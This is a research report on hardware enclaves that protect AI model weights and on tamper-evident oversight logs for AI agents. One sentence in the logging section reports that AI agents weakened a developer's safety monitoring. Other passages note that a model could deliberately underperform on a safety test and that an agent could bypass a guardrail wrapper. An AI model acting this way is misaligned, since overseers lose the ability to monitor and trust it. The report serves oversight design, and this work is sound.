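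It would still need the chip makers. The draft specifies accelerators that can shut out the host without help from the processor, encrypt the traffic among themselves and resist tampering. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach the makers while they are still designing the chips, since such features take years to develop. One remaining gap is that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. They mention that the model owner could address this by restricting the accelerator to a small set of programs that it had checked for leaks, both separately and in combination. The owner would have to do more engineering, but would not have to persuade Nvidia to change a chip.

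### Where to keep the key

Using the host's own key service is the most convenient arrangement because the service may already be able to check enclaves, which leaves the model owner less to build. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic show that an attacker would then need only to take over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's rules and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. The host could also bypass the rules.

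A host that holds the key can read the weights, but it gains little extra power to refuse, since it can already switch off the machines. A model owner that chooses this arrangement is protected from other tenants and some intruders, but it has to trust the host with the weights the enclave was meant to hide from it.

The model owner can instead run the key server on its own machines. It then has to protect a server that enclaves contact over the internet and write software that checks attestations correctly, both of which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult. A mistake in the checking software could let an attacker substitute a malicious program and still receive the key.

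An independent firm can do this work. Fortanix sells a service that checks the processor's evidence with AMD, Intel or Microsoft and the accelerator's with Nvidia before it releases a key. The host has the encrypted weights and the firm has the key, so neither can read the model alone. The firm could also stop the service by withholding the key. But the model owner still has the original weights, so it can encrypt them with a new key and hire another firm. Banks could replace a trusted service manager in much the same way.

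The third arrangement puts the machines at the customer's site, so the customer is also the host. The customer's data never has to leave the building, and no cloud provider can cut off the service. Nvidia's *Primary Roles* makes the model owner, or a firm it appoints, responsible for checking the evidence and releasing the key.

In Nvidia's loading sequence, however, the key server is on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against this if only software protects the key, because whoever runs the key server could decrypt the weights. A tamper-resistant key server would reduce the risk. But the customer also has the accelerators in its building and unlimited time to attack them, and their makers do not promise that the hardware will withstand such attacks. The model owner is therefore the party most likely to refuse, before it sends any weights.

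The key server's location also affects whether the model owner can later withdraw its consent. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers an emergency shutdown of key release. If the key server is on the model owner's machines, the owner can turn it off. If it is at the customer's site and the customer disconnects it from the internet, it may keep releasing keys under the last rules it received. The owner could set those rules to expire, but then the customer would need the owner's continued cooperation to restart a machine the customer had paid for.

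### When Intel approved the signers

Intel's SGX enclaves, introduced in 2015, show that a chip maker can decide which developers may use its enclaves to protect secrets. Any developer could run an enclave in test mode, but the machine's owner could then read its memory, so real secrets weren't safe there. To run in production, an enclave at first needed permission from a small Intel program on the same machine, which gave it only if the developer who had signed the enclave was on a list that Intel controlled.

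A company could therefore have finished software, willing customers and suitable machines but still need Intel's approval. Intel was like an operator that holds the master keys to a SIM. It later introduced processors with flexible launch control, which let the machine's owner decide whose approval an enclave needs. This moved the power from Intel to the host, not to the model owner.

Attestation went through Intel too. The first SGX processors signed their evidence without revealing which chip had signed it, and only an Intel service could check the signature. Companies had to register with Intel to use the service, which Intel closed in April 2025.

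The newer method lets other firms check the evidence themselves, using Intel's certificates. Some older processors did not support it, so their owners could not switch by updating software alone. Intel was replacing an old product, not trying to shut anyone out, but businesses that relied on the service had to change their software, and perhaps their machines, by Intel's deadline.

In the newer enclaves on AI servers, the model owner decides which code receives the key, and Intel does not have to approve the signer of each program. Intel's remaining power comes from the certificates, and Nvidia has the same power over its accelerators. A model owner can choose between Intel and AMD for the processor but has fewer alternatives to Nvidia for the accelerator.

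### Gatekeepers in each placement

The table assumes a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia accelerators. A firm counts as a gatekeeper even if the model owner could later replace it.

| Firm | Host also holds the keys | Model owner or independent firm holds the keys | Machines at the customer's site | How it can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper | Revokes the processor's certificate |
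| Nvidia | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper | Revokes the accelerator's certificate or ends access to its checking service |
| Cloud provider | Gatekeeper, and could read the weights | Gatekeeper | Not involved | Refuses to start the enclave or switches it off |
| Model owner | Gatekeeper at first, but the host could later override it | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper, but may lose control of a key server on site | Does not send the weights or withholds the key at the next start |
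| Independent key holder | Not involved | Gatekeeper if hired, but replaceable | Gatekeeper if hired, but replaceable | Withholds the key |
| Separate verifier | Gatekeeper if used, but replaceable | Gatekeeper if used, but replaceable | Gatekeeper if used, but replaceable | Rejects the evidence or goes offline |
| Customer | Can refuse only for itself | Can refuse only for itself | Gatekeeper, because it is the host | Sends no data or, at its own site, switches off the machines |

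## Are enclaves for model weights being deployed, and what holds them back?

By late 2026, a few companies were putting model weights in enclaves on machines that others owned or ran. Google appears to have gone furthest among the leading AI developers. Most of the other evidence of deployment comes from smaller companies, tests and previews.

### Gemini on customers' premises

In April 2025, Google announced that companies and governments would be able to run its Gemini AI models in their own data centres. Some of these organisations could not send their data to a cloud and had been using models with freely downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama. Anthropic and OpenAI did not then offer their latest models for use on customers' premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*.

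Gemini runs on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers install on site. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two forms. The air-gapped form has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. In the connected form, the customer provides the hardware and Google manages the software.

In the connected form of Google Distributed Cloud, Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, and remote attestation checks both the virtual machines and the software around them, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*. Each installation is a single machine of a type Google has certified. The documentation also links to training on protecting "model weights and prompt data in use".

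Nvidia, which makes the accelerators, has mostly advertised the protection of customers' data. In *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, Hecht says that nobody can view or change the customer's prompts and that the model owner can keep others away from the model. In *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum With the Latest Blackwell and Gemini*, Kumar mentions only prompts and the data customers use to adapt the model. But when the machine is in the customer's own building, the customer has less reason to worry about who runs it, and Google has more to lose because its weights are in a building it does not control.

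Google launched Gemini on-premises on schedule, but the connected form was slow to leave preview. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, promised a public preview on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in the third quarter of 2025. Google made the air-gapped form generally available that August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The connected form entered preview on 3 September. Google Cloud warned in its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) that the model might sometimes fail to deploy, and as of June 2026 the notes listed no later release. In April 2026, Google announced its latest Gemini Flash models on Blackwell for connected customers, again as a preview.

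Some customers run Gemini on their own premises. SiliconANGLE lists three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users. Samsung SDS told Google that it uses Gemini on site to predict when factory equipment will need maintenance and to check product quality. But Sambi, who quotes Samsung SDS, does not mention confidential computing, so it is unclear whether every customer runs Gemini in an enclave. Google has not published the number of installations.

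Google had fewer companies to persuade than most model owners would, because it owns the model and supplies the cloud software. It still needed chips from Nvidia and Intel and servers from Dell. In April 2026, the cloud provider Cirrascale began offering Gemini to its own clients on Google Distributed Cloud. If Cirrascale's machines work as Google's documentation describes, it is hosting weights that it cannot read. Fraga (2026) reports in *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros* that Google announced in November that Gemini was coming to Google Cloud Dedicated, its service for European customers who want a cloud under local control.

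Smaller developers also use enclaves for their weights. Deepgram, which makes speech software, works with Fortanix to keep its models and customers' recordings encrypted while the models run, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Nvidia also lists Apple, which will use confidential accelerators to expand the servers that handle AI requests from its devices. Apple mainly wants to protect its users' data, so its plan is weaker evidence of demand for protecting weights.

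### From the chip to the cloud

A model owner that rents machines can use an enclave only if a cloud provider offers one. In April 2026, Nvidia described a Google Cloud preview as the first cloud offering of confidential computing on Blackwell. That was about 16 months after Blackwell chips began shipping in volume, around the end of 2024, and 25 months after Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. The machines were still in preview in July, according to *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026).

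The delay was similar for Hopper, the previous generation. Its H100 accelerator got a confidential mode in July 2023. Microsoft made confidential H100 machines generally available 14 months later, in September 2024. Google Cloud was still previewing its own in 2025, according to Software Plaza's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Unveil Game-Changing AI Innovations Around Gemini, Blackwell*.

These machines are also too small for the largest language models, though a company could use them to protect a small speech model. Google's confidential H100 option has a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest model that Asad and Grunseid tested needs about 400 gigabytes for its weights alone. The Blackwell preview uses the RTX PRO 6000, a card with 96 gigabytes. The same model would have to be split across at least five of these cards, which lack the fast direct links that connect the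 accelerators in Nvidia's larger servers.

Nvidia's April announcement also covered Google's first machines with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A model owner that insisted on an enclave in Google's public cloud would therefore soon have been a generation behind. Nvidia expects Rubin to cut the cost of producing each word by up to a factor of ten. Even if Rubin only halves that cost, waiting for the confidential version could cost far more than any slowdown from the enclave.

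The big AI services have offered customers few ways to use models in enclaves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor or control AI models while they answer questions, including running them in an attested enclave. Using documentation from May 2026, Ansari found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which rent models to customers, did not let customers request an enclave or check that a model was running in one. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option for their own services. Because Google and Amazon both sold enclaves to customers who wanted to run their own software, Ansari attributes the lack of this option to product decisions rather than missing technology.

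That conclusion applies better to customers' privacy than to the security of weights. A customer has to see the attestation to know that its questions are private, but a model owner can check an enclave without telling customers, so Google or Anthropic could be protecting weights in ways their public documentation would not reveal. Ansari also counts a technology as available if a major provider sells the underlying product, whether or not it would stop a determined attacker. In a separate analysis, Ansari judges enclaves adequate in only two of twelve combinations of attacker and skill.

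### One developer, several kinds of chip

Leading developers run their models on other accelerators besides Nvidia's. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and OpenAI has agreed to buy chips from AMD and Broadcom. elsiejang1 (2026), in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, surveyed public documentation and concluded that only Nvidia's accelerators appeared to have their own enclaves.

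A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip. But Google has extended some similar protections to the TPU machines behind its Private AI Compute service, starting with the sixth generation. According to a Google technical brief, these machines run only attested software, keep administrators out, and are hardened against physical theft of data. Google runs this service on its own premises, and the protections do not give a customer such as Anthropic an enclave that it can check for itself before releasing a key to a rented TPU.

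Nvidia's accelerators differ from TPUs in that they isolate a customer's work and sign evidence that an outsider can check. The survey describes TPUs as lacking memory encryption on the chip, which can mislead readers comparing the two, because Nvidia's accelerators do not encrypt their main memory either; they block outside access to it.

Amazon can attest the software on a machine before the machine decrypts any weights, and its Nitro system keeps customers' work separate. But elsiejang1 found no equivalent of Nvidia's protection on Amazon's Trainium or Inferentia chips. AMD's accelerators can connect to an enclave on an AMD processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this weaker arrangement for accelerators without an enclave.

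Even on Nvidia's largest servers, a model owner has to trust the host with part of the machine. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300 accelerators, which exchange data through switches. The model owner can get evidence from the processors and the accelerators, but cannot verify the program that sets up the switches, or the routes it has chosen, because the host runs that program. The accelerators encrypt their traffic, which should limit what the host could learn by rerouting it.

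Rubin may help, because Nvidia designed its rack-scale version to extend confidential computing across all 72 accelerators, the CPUs and the links between them. Nvidia also makes the CPUs, so the model owner would no longer need Intel or AMD to vouch for the hardware but would rely even more on Nvidia. Nvidia's announcement of Google's Rubin machines does not mention a confidential mode. If Rubin follows the earlier pattern, the chip could have the feature a year or more before a public cloud offers it.

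Using several kinds of chip makes a model owner less dependent on any one supplier, but it also makes it harder to require an enclave for every copy of the weights. A thief needs only one copy, so protecting the copies on Nvidia accelerators achieves little if an identical copy on another chip is easier to steal. If Anthropic required an on-chip enclave for every copy of a model, it would have to stop running that model on TPUs and Trainium, and would then depend on Nvidia to run it at all.

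### How much speed an enclave costs

Calculations inside the accelerator run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal performance on the multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. The slowdown comes mainly from moving encrypted data and commands between the processor and the accelerator, or between accelerators.

Asad and Grunseid found that each command to an accelerator took about 12 millionths of a second longer in confidential mode. These delays add up because a model may need many commands to produce each word. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands so the processor could send them all at once, the step took only 4% longer. Much of the slowdown therefore depends on software written before enclaves mattered.

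In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla company, tested a machine that anyone could rent from Google Cloud. The table compares their results with those from Blackwell. Speed is the number of words or pieces of words that the machine produces or processes per second.

| Test | Accelerators | Model and work | Speed lost |
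|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training their own models | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about one request a second | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, continuous answers | 13% |
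| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, continuous answers | 28% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, ten requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, five requests a second | 17% |

The table divides every speed difference by normal speed. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower speed, so they report larger gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models. The 1% loss on GPT-OSS-120B understates what a busy machine would lose, because requests came in so slowly that the machine had time to spare. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance. The tuned tests support that figure, but a company that switched on confidential mode without tuning could lose much more. Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30–40% with standard software.

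Some fixes are easy. In another test of Qwen3.6-27B, Yin and Wang measured 4,522 words or word pieces a second normally and 3,550 in confidential mode. The software was set to overlap data transfers, which the encrypted connection cannot do. Switching this off raised the speed to 4,104 and cut the loss from 21% to 9%. They also reduced the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to about 8, so a host could restart a crashed model much sooner.

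Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid work for another company that does. Both companies have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable, although Yin and Wang also published their worst results. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

Whether the slowdown matters depends on how many machines it affects. Suppose a model owner spends $1 billion a year on machines, and the theft of its weights would cost it $500 million. If an enclave slows the machines by 3%, the owner needs about $31 million of extra machines to make up for it. That is worth paying if the enclave lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least six percentage points. If the slowdown is 17%, the extra machines cost about $205 million, and the yearly chance of theft has to fall by 41 points.

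At a single customer's site where the machines cost $5 million a year, a 17% loss adds only about $1 million a year. The enclave pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by a fifth of a percentage point. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a developer might use enclaves at a few risky sites long before using them for its main service.

### When the host can open the machine

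In autumn 2025, several groups of researchers defeated enclaves using cheap equipment and physical access to the server. Each group put a device between the processor and its memory. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built theirs for about $50 and used it against Intel's SGX and AMD's enclaves in an attack they called Battering RAM. In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted an SGX signing key with equipment costing less than $1,000.

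Those attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. A third attack, TEE.fail, also cost less than $1,000 and worked on newer servers, including those with the Intel technology that Asad and Grunseid used. The researchers recovered signing keys from the processor. They also showed that an attacker with such a key could make an AI program appear to be running in an Nvidia enclave when it had no such protection.

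Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical security in the data centre could reduce the risk. These replies are reasonable if the host is honest, because an outside thief would have to get into a guarded building, open the right server and attach a device unnoticed.

Model owners most want an enclave when another party has access to the building and the server, and as much time as it needs to attack the hardware. That party could be a dishonest host, a customer that runs Gemini on its own premises, or a government that can order a local data centre to cooperate.

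A stolen signing key makes matters worse because the attacker doesn't have to attack the model owner's chosen machine. The attacker could extract the key from a genuine processor bought elsewhere and use it to sign false evidence for an unprotected machine. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, the model owner would then send the decryption key to the attacker. The owner could accept only processors it knows are in a particular guarded building, but then it has to trust the guards as well as the chip.

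Enclaves are still useful against attackers who break in over the network and administrators who never go near the servers, so a company worried mainly about those threats could reasonably use them now. But a company that would not trust the host with unencrypted weights should not assume that today's enclaves make the host safe. These results seem to justify RAND's requirement that an enclave resist physical attack.

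### Keeping the weights on trusted premises

A model owner that finds enclaves too weak or unavailable can keep its weights in trusted data centres. It can limit the number of copies, encrypt them on disk and give only a few employees access. Guards, locked server rooms and staff checks provide much of the remaining protection. Customers send their questions to the model and never receive the weights.

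Most leading models apparently reach the public without an enclave protecting their weights. Nvidia's April 2026 announcement describes OpenAI running some of its most demanding work, including ChatGPT, on large Blackwell systems in Google's cloud. Nvidia says no cloud had offered confidential computing on Blackwell before Google previewed it on smaller machines. OpenAI may have had a private arrangement with Google, but the public evidence suggests that it put valuable weights on a competitor's machines without an enclave. Presumably OpenAI was satisfied with a contract, ordinary controls and the damage that a theft would do to Google's cloud business.

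Ordinary controls do not stop a trusted employee with enough access, or a state that can compel the host to hand over data. They also exclude customers whose data must stay on site, so Google developed a version of Gemini that runs on customers' sites. Those customers can instead use models with downloadable weights. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget in 2025 that many clients were already using Llama and trying DeepSeek. Dekate expected most companies' AI to run in the cloud in the long term, but some data to stay on site permanently.

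The fallback makes enclaves less urgent because a developer can sell most customers access to its best model without them. The developer loses customers who insist on keeping their data in-house, and it accepts some risk from the host, but it does not have to delay the whole service until chip makers and cloud providers are ready.

### Technical limits, weak demand or a partner's refusal?

Technical limits are the best-supported explanation for what holds enclaves back in the most demanding uses. Physical attacks on them work, and a model owner cannot verify how the host has set up the switches in a large Nvidia server. TPUs and Trainium have no enclave on the accelerator that outsiders can use. Slower performance is a weaker explanation, since tuned software can reduce the slowdown to a few percent on current hardware.

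Enclaves are uncommon even where they would help, and these limits do not explain why. Tests by Yin and Wang and by Asad and Grunseid show that Blackwell's larger servers could run big models in confidential mode by early 2026, but the first public cloud preview used a smaller card. The services Ansari studied did not offer enclaves to customers. Providers had probably decided that other products would sell better.

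The little direct evidence on demand points the same way. elsiejang1 learned at the 2025 workshop that Nvidia had begun its research into confidential accelerators because a single customer asked. The Google representative there said more demand might lead Google to plan the feature for its TPUs. These are one attendee's recollections, and a supplier that has not built a feature may find it convenient to blame low demand.

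AI developers had publicly asked for such chips. In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending such protections to AI accelerators. The same month, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework. Seventeen months later, Google's TPUs still lacked confidential computing. Google owns both the lab and the chip business, so a failure to agree with another company cannot be the main reason for the delay. Either the engineering was hard or Google thought other features mattered more.

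There is no public case of a chip maker, cloud provider or verifier refusing to let a willing model owner run its weights in an enclave. This is only moderately reassuring, because companies would negotiate these terms in private, as banks and mobile operators usually did. A cloud provider can also obstruct a project without refusing, by taking two years to offer the right machine.

A model owner that rents chips may be unable to tell weak demand from delay by a partner. If Anthropic wants an enclave on TPUs, it has to wait until Google considers the feature worth building, and Google may be waiting for more customers to ask. Meanwhile, Anthropic can run its models on TPUs under ordinary controls or move its most sensitive work to Nvidia accelerators, so depending on Google for the enclave doesn't delay its models.

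## Who would keep an oversight log, and who would insist on it?

A model owner that distrusts enclaves can keep its weights in its own guarded buildings, because nobody else has to be convinced that the weights are safe. An oversight log, however, has to convince people outside the firm, such as a regulator investigating an accident or a customer whose files an AI agent has deleted. They may need the log most when an accurate record would do the most damage to the firm that wrote it.

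### Making a log hard to alter

In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so that later changes can be detected. In a simplified version, each entry's hash is calculated by multiplying the previous entry's hash by 7, adding the number in the new entry and keeping the last two digits. For example, an AI agent's log has three entries, and the operator later changes the second from 45 deleted files to 5.

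| Entry | Hash it carries | Its own hash | Its own hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sent 12 emails | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Deleted 45 files | 12 | 29 | 89 |
| 3. Sent 30 emails | 29 | 33 | Link broken: it carries 29, but entry 2 now gives 89 |

The second entry's hash was originally 29, because 7 × 12 + 45 = 129. After the change it is 89, but the third entry still carries 29, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break.

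An operator that controls the whole log can repair it by making the third entry carry 89. The third entry's own hash then changes from 33 to 53, and the forged chain is consistent throughout. Only someone who wrote down 33 beforehand can tell that it is forged.

The toy hash is also easy to cheat, because 145 deleted files would give the same hash as 45. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that give the same result.

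The operator therefore has to give outsiders the latest hash before it has any reason to change the log. It also signs the hash so it cannot later deny sending it. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes and a typical signature 64, so sending a signed hash every hour adds up to less than a megabyte a year. The signed hashes reveal almost nothing about the log's contents.

These signed summaries leave some gaps. If an agent deletes a customer's files at 2.10 and the next summary is due at 3.00, the operator has 50 minutes to rewrite the entry. The operator could also keep two versions of the log and send the hash of one to its auditor and the hash of the other to a regulator, who would notice only if they compared them. Publishing every summary in one public register prevents that. If the operator destroys the log, it cannot be recovered from the summaries, so somebody else may need a copy of the entries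 too.

Outsiders sometimes need to check one entry without seeing the rest, which may contain other customers' data. A hash tree makes this possible. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left, which it signs and sends out. With about a million entries, this takes 20 rounds. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies it along with 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes.

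The host could also restore an older copy of the log. If it switches off an enclave on Friday and restarts it with Tuesday's copy, all the links and signatures are valid but three days of entries are missing. An enclave without permanent storage has no record of where the log ended. One remedy is a counter that can only go up, kept in tamper-resistant hardware. The enclave increases it with each entry, and after a restart rejects any log that ends at a lower number. Alternatively, the enclave can fetch the latest signed summary from an outsider before it starts. This needs no special counter, but it does not protect entries made since the last summary, and the enclave cannot restart while the outsider is offline.

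Without an enclave, an operator can rewrite the last 50 minutes of the log by signing new entries. If an enclave holds the signing key, the operator would have to trick the approved program or extract the key by physical attack, and even then it could not change entries covered by summaries that outsiders already hold. Physical attacks are therefore less damaging to logs than to weights, since a thief who breaks into an enclave once can take the whole model.

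### What a valid log can leave out

Hardware can show that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but it can show that the log is complete only if every relevant action has to go through the program that keeps the log. One way to ensure this is to give that program, instead of the agent, the passwords for the mail server and the customer database. The agent cannot log in itself, so it has to ask the program to act for it, and the program records each request before carrying it out. But a fault in the logging program then stops all the agent's work. The log also covers only what the agent does through those accounts, so it would miss actions by employees who have their own passwords or by a second agent that doesn't use the logging program.

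A developer's internal research is harder to route through a single logging point because staff train, copy and test models on many machines. They may not have connected the log to the experiment that interests a regulator. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so the logging point has to be out of reach of the AI system as well as the staff.

Even a complete list of events may not show who was responsible. *AI Identity* reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, so a log might show that somebody with the key deleted a file, but not which agent did it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that many serious failures come from how people delegate work to an AI system and supervise it. Ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss these failures. For example, a log could show that a manager clicked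 "approve" but not whether the manager understood what would happen next.

### Testing a model inside an enclave

A safety test produces another kind of record that outsiders may want to rely on. The developer does not want to give the auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to give the developer the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets to an enclave on someone else's machine. Their design has three steps:

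1. If the model is too large for the enclave that will test it, the developer first loads it into another enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight less precisely. The hardware attests that the smaller version came from the larger one.
2. The developer and the auditor check the testing enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score. A signed statement in a public register links the score to hashes of the model and the test.
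3. When somebody later uses the model, an enclave first checks that its hash matches the one in the register. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the model's score.

They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. These had no accelerator, so the model ran on four cores of an ordinary processor, with each weight cut to four bits. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran it without an enclave and on an Nvidia accelerator, where it used 16-bit weights.

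| Measure | Enclave, four cores | Four cores, no enclave | Nvidia L40S, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or word pieces per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 words or word pieces | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct general-knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the accelerator, mostly because it ran without one. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times, but that matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. They expected an accelerator with its own enclave to reduce the overhead to about five times. That now looks pessimistic, since tuned tests on newer Nvidia hardware have lost only a few percent of speed.

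A small test would be affordable even on the prototype. If each of the 500 prompts, with its answer, came to 500 words or word pieces, the test would cost about $15 in the enclave and 30 cents on the accelerator. But the enclave would take 38 hours instead of the accelerator's 21 minutes, and a leading model would be far too large for this hardware.

The signed score shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test. The signature would be valid even if the test were a poor measure of danger or the model deliberately did badly on it. Similarly, proof that a smaller version came from the full model doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the reduced model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, though it also had less room for text.

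All sides also have to trust Amazon, which runs the machines and signs the attestations. They could repeat the audit on several makers' enclaves and let each reader decide which attestation to believe, but then a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights and the test questions.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and blocks anything that breaks its rules. People who use somebody else's agent cannot see whether the developer switched on the advertised guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use an enclave to prove that the guardrail is on.

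The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which handles all the agent's inputs, outputs and requests to use tools. The enclave measures the wrapper and then loads the private agent. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement containing the wrapper's fingerprint and a hash of the question and answer. The user can compare the fingerprint with the published code.

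This gives an agent inside the enclave the single channel that a complete log needs. But the developer could run another copy outside the enclave and send the user its answers. The user would notice only by asking for proof that the answers came from the enclave.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on an Amazon enclave with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In 210 attempts, they changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed statement or the answer, and the checks caught every change. Answers in one set took an average of 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and signing added about a tenth of a second.

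The enclave needed a machine that cost about $140 a month, 18.5 times as much as a basic one at about $8. The difference matters to a hobbyist but not to a company whose agent handles customers' money.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also study it for ways around it. An agent that can run its own commands inside the enclave might bypass the wrapper, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions.

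The prototype also ran Llama Guard on an outside service. The enclave could show that the wrapper had sent a message there for checking, but users had to trust the service to run the right model.

### Four possible keepers

The signed summaries can go to almost anyone, because they are tiny and reveal little. Deciding who should keep the entries themselves is harder, because they may include users' conversations and details of how a developer trains its models.

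The developer has the best access to events, including experiments inside the company. It already has most of the data, so keeping the log exposes nothing to another firm. Storage is also cheap. If a service has a billion conversations a day at 10 kilobytes each, keeping each one for six months would cost about $440,000 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month. But the developer also has the strongest reason to change or lose the log, since it may become evidence in a case against the company.

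A cloud provider can record when machines start, how hard they work and how much data leaves them. But an enclave is meant to hide the questions, answers and weights from the provider, and the better it does this, the less the provider can record about what the AI system did. A developer that uses several clouds would also leave only part of the record with each. The provider does not want to lose a large customer, and it may sell competing models. If its records contained signs of trouble, people could later ask why it did not act.

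An independent auditor has less to lose from bad findings, but the developer usually pays its fees and decides what it can see. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But it also lets the developer forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or take anything away, so an auditor under those restrictions could read a log but not keep it.

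A public body can have a legal right to the entries and does not depend on the developer for business. It would still have reasons to be selective, for example if another part of government used the same AI system. Holding the entries would also give the state a large collection of private conversations, which many users would oppose. Schnabl and colleagues describe regulators as short of resources, and their design would shift the cost of audits to developers. Illinois similarly charges large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law.

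| Keeper | Access to events | Conflict of interest | Exposure of trade secrets and user data | Liability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, including internal work | Strongest | Little beyond what it already holds | The log may be evidence against it | Low |
| Cloud provider | Machines and network traffic, but not the contents of an enclave | Sells to the developer and may compete with it | Low with an enclave, high without one | Others may blame it for ignoring signs of trouble | Low for basic records |
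| Independent auditor | Whatever the developer or the law allows | The developer usually pays it | Another firm could leak the data | Others may blame it for missing something | High, because it needs expert staff and secure storage |
| Public body | As wide as its legal powers | No commercial interest, but possibly a political one | The state would hold private conversations | Usually harder to sue | High, though developers may pay through fees |

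The liability column is the least certain, because *AI Identity* found that no jurisdiction had set rules for who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm. Anyone considering keeping the log therefore cannot easily work out what liability they would take on. For now, the developer will probably have to hold the entries, because nobody else sees enough to write them, but someone else should hold the summaries.

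### Who benefits from the record

An enclave for weights protects the company that pays for it, but a log mainly helps other people and may be the best evidence against the company. With a log, victims can find out what happened, regulators can decide whether to act, and other developers can avoid the same mistake.

In a hypothetical accident, a log that proves the developer was at fault costs it an extra $200 million, because nobody could have proved this without the log. A log that clears the developer saves it $50 million. Ignoring hardware costs, the developer gains only if it expects the log to clear it in more than 80% of accidents, since 0.8 × 50 = 0.2 × 200. This calculation leaves out the benefit to victims and regulators.

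Developers have reasons to keep ordinary logs, which help them fix faults, bill customers and catch misuse. They have much less reason to give up the ability to change those logs or to let outsiders check them. An enclave for logs therefore has to offer the developer something that an ordinary database does not.

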